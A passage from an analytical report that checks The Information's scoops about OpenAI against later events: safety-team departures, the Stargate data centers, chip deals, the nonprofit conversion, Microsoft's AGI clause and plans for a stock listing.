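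The report was confirmed, but it came only a day before OpenAI's announcement. The Strawberry launch story came two days ahead. The Information's dates for models have been excellent this close to a launch, when the decision has usually been made and many employees know about it. The August 2024 story, which reported doubts about whether Strawberry would launch that year, shows how much less even well-placed sources know a few weeks earlier.

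### Safety staff: who announced what

The best-known departures from OpenAI's safety staff were announced publicly rather than leaked. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Jan Leike, who led the long-term safety team with him, followed immediately with a two-word post, "I resigned," as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike soon said publicly that he left because he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Mira Murati announced her exit that September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*. The three safety employees OpenAI fired in 2026 complained in an open letter.

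The Information was more useful when neither the company nor the employee had announced anything. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the safety team and was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo relied on one person and said it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

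Aschenbrenner gave his side in June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. "That's the leak," he said, as quoted by NDTV. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that he had taken out anything sensitive, that sharing such documents was normal at the time, and that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline.

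He also described an earlier dispute that The Information's article did not mention. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors and, after a major security incident, had sent it to board members. The personnel department gave him a formal warning and, by his account in Futurism, called the memo, which discussed the Chinese Communist Party, "racist" and "unconstructive." He said that when OpenAI fired him months later, it told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning," as quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI did not reply to Transformer, but it told Business Insider that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

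OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, and the reason it gave included a leak, so the April report was correct on both points about him. The word "allegedly" was justified, because he denies that the document contained secrets. If he is right about the memo, the report gave readers the company's reason without the part that made the company look worst, which often happens when a report relies on a single source. Aschenbrenner's account can't establish what OpenAI held against Izmailov, so the report is partly confirmed.

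### Madry's "bigger role"

On July 23, 2024, The Information ran a story by Palazzolo headlined "OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman." Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had set up OpenAI's Preparedness team the year before to check models for "catastrophic risks" before release. OpenAI had told employees that he would take on a "bigger role within the research organization," working on reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent.

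Reuters (2024) reported that Altman replied the same day, saying that Madry was working on a "very important research project" and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would run the team in the meantime. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the phrase about a bigger role. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* confirmed the move through its own sources and credited The Information with reporting it first. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work.

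His reassignment is confirmed, but whether it was a demotion is disputed. The headline verb "removes" suggested that it was, based on one person's impression, and that suggestion remains untested. OpenAI's account was more plausible than it may have sounded, because reasoning was about to become its main line of research and o1 came out seven weeks later. Even so, a researcher on an important project has less influence over safety than the head of the team that tests models before release.

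### Three exits that were really two

Less than two weeks later, on August 5, *Trio of OpenAI Leaders Depart, Take Leave of Absence* (Palazzolo, Victor and Efrati) reported that Greg Brockman, the president and a cofounder, was taking extended leave, that John Schulman, another cofounder, had gone to Anthropic, and that Peter Deng, a product leader, had left. Only Schulman's exit had much to do with safety, although coverage tended to group the three together. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), for example, counted Brockman's sabbatical as part of the same shake-up.

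Schulman confirmed his move on X, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and return to hands-on research. He added that he was not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." The statement, which Data Center Dynamics printed, is the best available evidence of his reasons, though he may have been polite about a former employer. Three months earlier, Leike had complained that his team sometimes struggled to get computing power, so the two men either had different experiences or differed in how willing they were to discuss them.

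Brockman said he was taking a sabbatical through the end of the year. Some summaries of The Information's story said he was leaving OpenAI, but the original headline did not. He returned, and in April 2026 he briefed reporters on GPT-5.5. Reporters could not immediately reach Deng, and the report of his exit initially relied on one person with direct knowledge. The Information's reporting on Schulman and Brockman is confirmed.

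The Information reported that the three moves were unrelated. That autumn, "Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn: Turf Wars, Burnout, Compensation Demands," by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, gave a broader explanation for the turnover. These are ordinary reasons for leaving a fast-growing company, and they may explain more of the exits than any dispute over safety. But people seldom announce that they are leaving over pay, and OpenAI has no reason to publicize a turf war, so explanations like these will mostly stay untested.

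The Spud story of March 2026 also reported that Altman had told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale."

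## Computing deals, restructuring and the stock market listing

Altman had been planning data centers on that scale for at least two years. On March 29, 2024, Gardizy and Efrati reported in The Information that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer in the United States called Stargate, with millions of specialized chips and a cost of up to $100 billion. They cited three people involved in private conversations about the proposal. The cost estimate came from one person who had spoken to Altman about it and another who had seen some of Microsoft's early estimates. Microsoft would probably pay for it. The launch was planned for 2028, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). DBTA's *Microsoft and OpenAI Reportedly Working on $100 Billion Data Center Project* adds that Stargate was the last of five phases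 and that Microsoft was already working on the fourth, a smaller machine.

Ten months later, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) used the name for a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX also put in equity. Microsoft was not among these first investors, but OpenAI named it as a technology partner and said OpenAI would keep increasing its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

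| Claim | March 2024 report | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Stargate | OpenAI used it in January 2025 | Confirmed |
| Scale | One supercomputer for up to $100 billion | A $500 billion plan spread over several sites | Untested |
| Partner | Microsoft would probably pay | SoftBank led the financing | Overtaken |
| Date | Launch in 2028 | First building running in September 2025 | Overtaken |

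A code name is hard to guess, so the match on "Stargate" is good evidence that the sources knew of a real plan. It also supports the claim that Microsoft was the partner. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in March 2024, so a supercomputer planned for OpenAI then would almost have had to be Microsoft's.

The $100 billion figure is harder to check because Microsoft's estimates have never become public. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately," but that was the first installment of a different plan, and the match is probably a coincidence. The report was at least right that data centers would become much more expensive. It put the cost at 100 times that of some of the biggest data centers of the day, which implies about $1 billion for each of those. OpenAI's first Stargate site has cost roughly 30 times as much.

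### What OpenAI and its partners have built

Land clearing at that site, in Abilene, Texas, began in May 2024, so the new venture started with a project already under way. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks construction through satellite images and company filings, reports that the first building became fully operational around late September 2025. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the other two were running by November 1, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

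Epoch AI extrapolated its estimate for the last two buildings from how long an earlier one took, and it has counted buildings as operating too early before. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the seven US sites, counted four buildings in operation at Abilene. Five days later, Oracle gave a figure that implied only two were operating.

Even when finished, Abilene would be smaller than the machine in the 2024 report. Crusoe, which built the site, has disclosed 50,000 chips per building, or 400,000 in all, whereas Gardizy and Efrati had written of millions. The other six sites had no computing capacity in April. The second Texas site, a few miles from Abilene, still had none in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, although it should eventually cost $53 billion. Epoch AI expected five of the six to be complete in late 2028, the year given in the 2024 report.

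OpenAI's own account is more positive. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. "Securing" here means that OpenAI had signed contracts for the capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Abilene at full size draws about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, roughly an eighth of that total. Bloomberg also notes that Stargate has become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans, which makes it almost impossible to say that Stargate has failed.

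Because of the same change, another report by The Information can't be checked. Soon after the January 2025 announcement, the publication reported that OpenAI and SoftBank were each committing $19 billion to the venture. OpenAI's announcement named the investors but gave no amounts.

The Information's later coverage of Abilene was less flattering to OpenAI. According to its reporting, as summarized in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the data center went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. An OpenAI engineer told the reporters that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach "has definitely not been cheap." Satellite images can't show outages, and nobody else seems to have confirmed these. The delays are better documented. Building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for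 the third and fourth buildings, but Cleanview found that they were still not online in June. OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft, which was supposed to finance Stargate, then signed up with Crusoe for the neighboring 900 megawatts.

### Google's chips and OpenAI's own

In June 2025 Gardizy and Liu reported in The Information that OpenAI had recently begun renting Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), "to power ChatGPT and other products." A person involved in the arrangement told them that this was the first time OpenAI had used non-Nvidia chips in a meaningful way. According to Babu's summary for Reuters, OpenAI hoped to make inference cheaper, and Google was withholding its most powerful chips from its rival.

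OpenAI answered within two days and, unusually, addressed the substance. A spokesperson said the company was in early testing with some TPUs and had no current plans to deploy them at scale, according to a Reuters story that GDN Online carried.

The two accounts agree that OpenAI was using Google's chips but conflict over the purpose. OpenAI may have sent a small share of ChatGPT's traffic to TPUs and called that a test. If so, the use was hardly "meaningful," and the headline about a "win against Nvidia" was too strong.

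Later evidence favors OpenAI's version. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed a partnership with OpenAI in July 2025, but in the remarks The American Bazaar quoted, he spoke about cloud services in general and did not mention TPUs. In November the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI "hasn't even deployed TPUs yet." It estimated that OpenAI had still saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips, because Nvidia was offering investment to keep its largest customers from leaving. If that is right, OpenAI and Google both stood to gain from any story about a switch to Google. A single source from inside the arrangement deserved more caution than usual. The report is partly confirmed, since OpenAI had the chips, but they probably were not powering ChatGPT at the time.

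OpenAI now seems to want large numbers of Google's chips. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* (October 2026) again relied on one person and could not establish the price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) covered the same plan. A few days later, LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) said OpenAI had half-confirmed it, after its partner Oracle did. That is enough to call the plan's existence confirmed, but the size of any purchase is unverified.

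The purchase planned for late 2026 doesn't confirm the 2025 story, because it isn't evidence of what ChatGPT was running on 16 months earlier. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's denial, which covered only the company's plans at the time.

The Information's report on OpenAI and Broadcom is confirmed. In July 2024 the publication reported that OpenAI was talking to Broadcom, which designs chips for other companies, about developing a chip for OpenAI. The two companies announced an agreement in October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, with the first due in the second half of 2026. In June 2026 they presented a chip called Jalapeno. It is an accelerator for inference (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

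### The nonprofit and Microsoft's share

OpenAI needed outside money for all this, and its legal structure made it harder to raise. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board.

In June 2024 The Information reported that Altman had told some shareholders the company might become a for-profit business outside the nonprofit board's control. He said one option was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit was core to its mission and would continue to exist. The nonprofit did continue to exist, but this reply did not rule out its losing control of the business.

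OpenAI published almost exactly that plan on December 27, 2024. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work. On May 5, 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the new company and the right to appoint its directors.

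The June 2024 report therefore gets two verdicts. The public benefit corporation is confirmed, and the end of nonprofit control is overtaken. This is the clearest example of an overtaken report in the site's OpenAI coverage, because OpenAI published the plan before abandoning it, so the evidence that it existed doesn't depend on the site's reporting.

Microsoft's share of the new company took longer to settle. In June 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to accept a stake of about 33 percent in return for giving up its rights to future profits. Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent, worth some $135 billion, but disclosed that its stake would have been 32.5 percent without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The report is confirmed, because the undiluted stake is very close to the reported figure and OpenAI appears to have got roughly what it asked for.

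### The $100 billion definition of AGI

Under an unusual clause in its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on the definition of AGI, which researchers have never agreed on.

In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to the article's one-line summary, the definition "still leaves some room for interpretation." Much of that room comes from the word "could," because a system might be capable of earning $100 billion long before it had done so, and someone would have to judge whether it was capable.

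The reported clause is better understood as protection for Microsoft than as evidence that OpenAI thinks of AGI as a sum of money, which is how readers often took the story. OpenAI forecasts that it will use up cash every year until 2030, so a profit test would have preserved Microsoft's rights for years, however capable the models became.

The terms the companies announced in October 2025 dealt with the same problem differently. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that come after AGI. These terms support the report's premise that the contract depended on AGI and that the two sides needed some way to decide when it had arrived. The published terms don't mention profits, so they don't confirm or refute the $100 billion figure, which matters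 much less under the new arrangement.

### The approach to Anthropic

In November 2023, the week Altman was fired, The Information reported that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about merging the two companies and replacing Altman. Sworn testimony has since confirmed the report. Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, turned the offer down.

Sutskever, who was on the board at the time, testified about this in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the board had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he had been unhappy about the idea. The talks were short. He did not know whether the director Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, so his testimony does not establish that the board "approached" Anthropic. It does confirm the merger talks,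 which had seemed the least believable part of the report. The report has held up much better than the claim that Q* led to the firing.

### The listing

OpenAI's conversion also made a stock market listing possible. In April 2026 The Information reported that Friar had doubts about going public. A Semafor column that month acknowledged that the site had been first to report slowing revenue growth, and said it "sounds even worse" for a finance chief to have reservations about a listing because of it.

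OpenAI has since confirmed the slowdown. According to Deutscher, Brockman said in November that growth had been slow in the first half of the year but had picked up after GPT-5.6 launched in June. Some of the alarm in April, however, came from a mistaken comparison. Semafor calculated growth of 19 percent for 2026 by comparing an annualized rate of about $25 billion with $21 billion for 2025. But the $21 billion was also an annualized rate, from the end of December, so the calculation covered only the first few months of growth in 2026. By the end of November, the rate was more than double the $21 billion.

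In early June, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially for a US listing. A source told Reuters that the listing might happen in September at a valuation of up to $1 trillion (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*). OpenAI did not list in September, and Altman then said it would not go public in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* mentions his statement and reports early talks with investors about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

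Friar's reported doubts are untested. Events went the way she is said to have expected, but the delay can't show what she believed in April. OpenAI also filed for a listing two months after the report, so either her doubts were about timing, or she changed her mind, or Altman overruled her. The September date, which came from Reuters' source and not from The Information, is best called overtaken, because OpenAI's filing shows that it was preparing to list.

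The report of a private round was largely accurate. Investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on November 6 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, sources told Bloomberg, and the company hoped to add up to $9 billion more. It has had trouble raising the rest. By early December OpenAI had given investors extra time, as Dina reported.

The postponement also delays what is likely to be the best check on The Information's financial reporting. A company that files confidentially with the regulator must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI's filing would contain audited accounts, the terms of its main contracts and its spending commitments. In July The Information put OpenAI's chip and data center commitments at more than $665 billion, according to Deutscher. That is less than half of the $1.4 trillion that Gerstner had asked Altman about the year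 before. The larger number may include plans that OpenAI never turned into binding contracts, but only the filing can show how much it owes.

Deutscher reported in November that OpenAI planned to list in 2027. It may have to accept a lower valuation than it got from private investors. Dina noted that two investors had told the Financial Times that OpenAI might go public below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improves quickly. Anthropic had listed the month before at $1.5 trillion.
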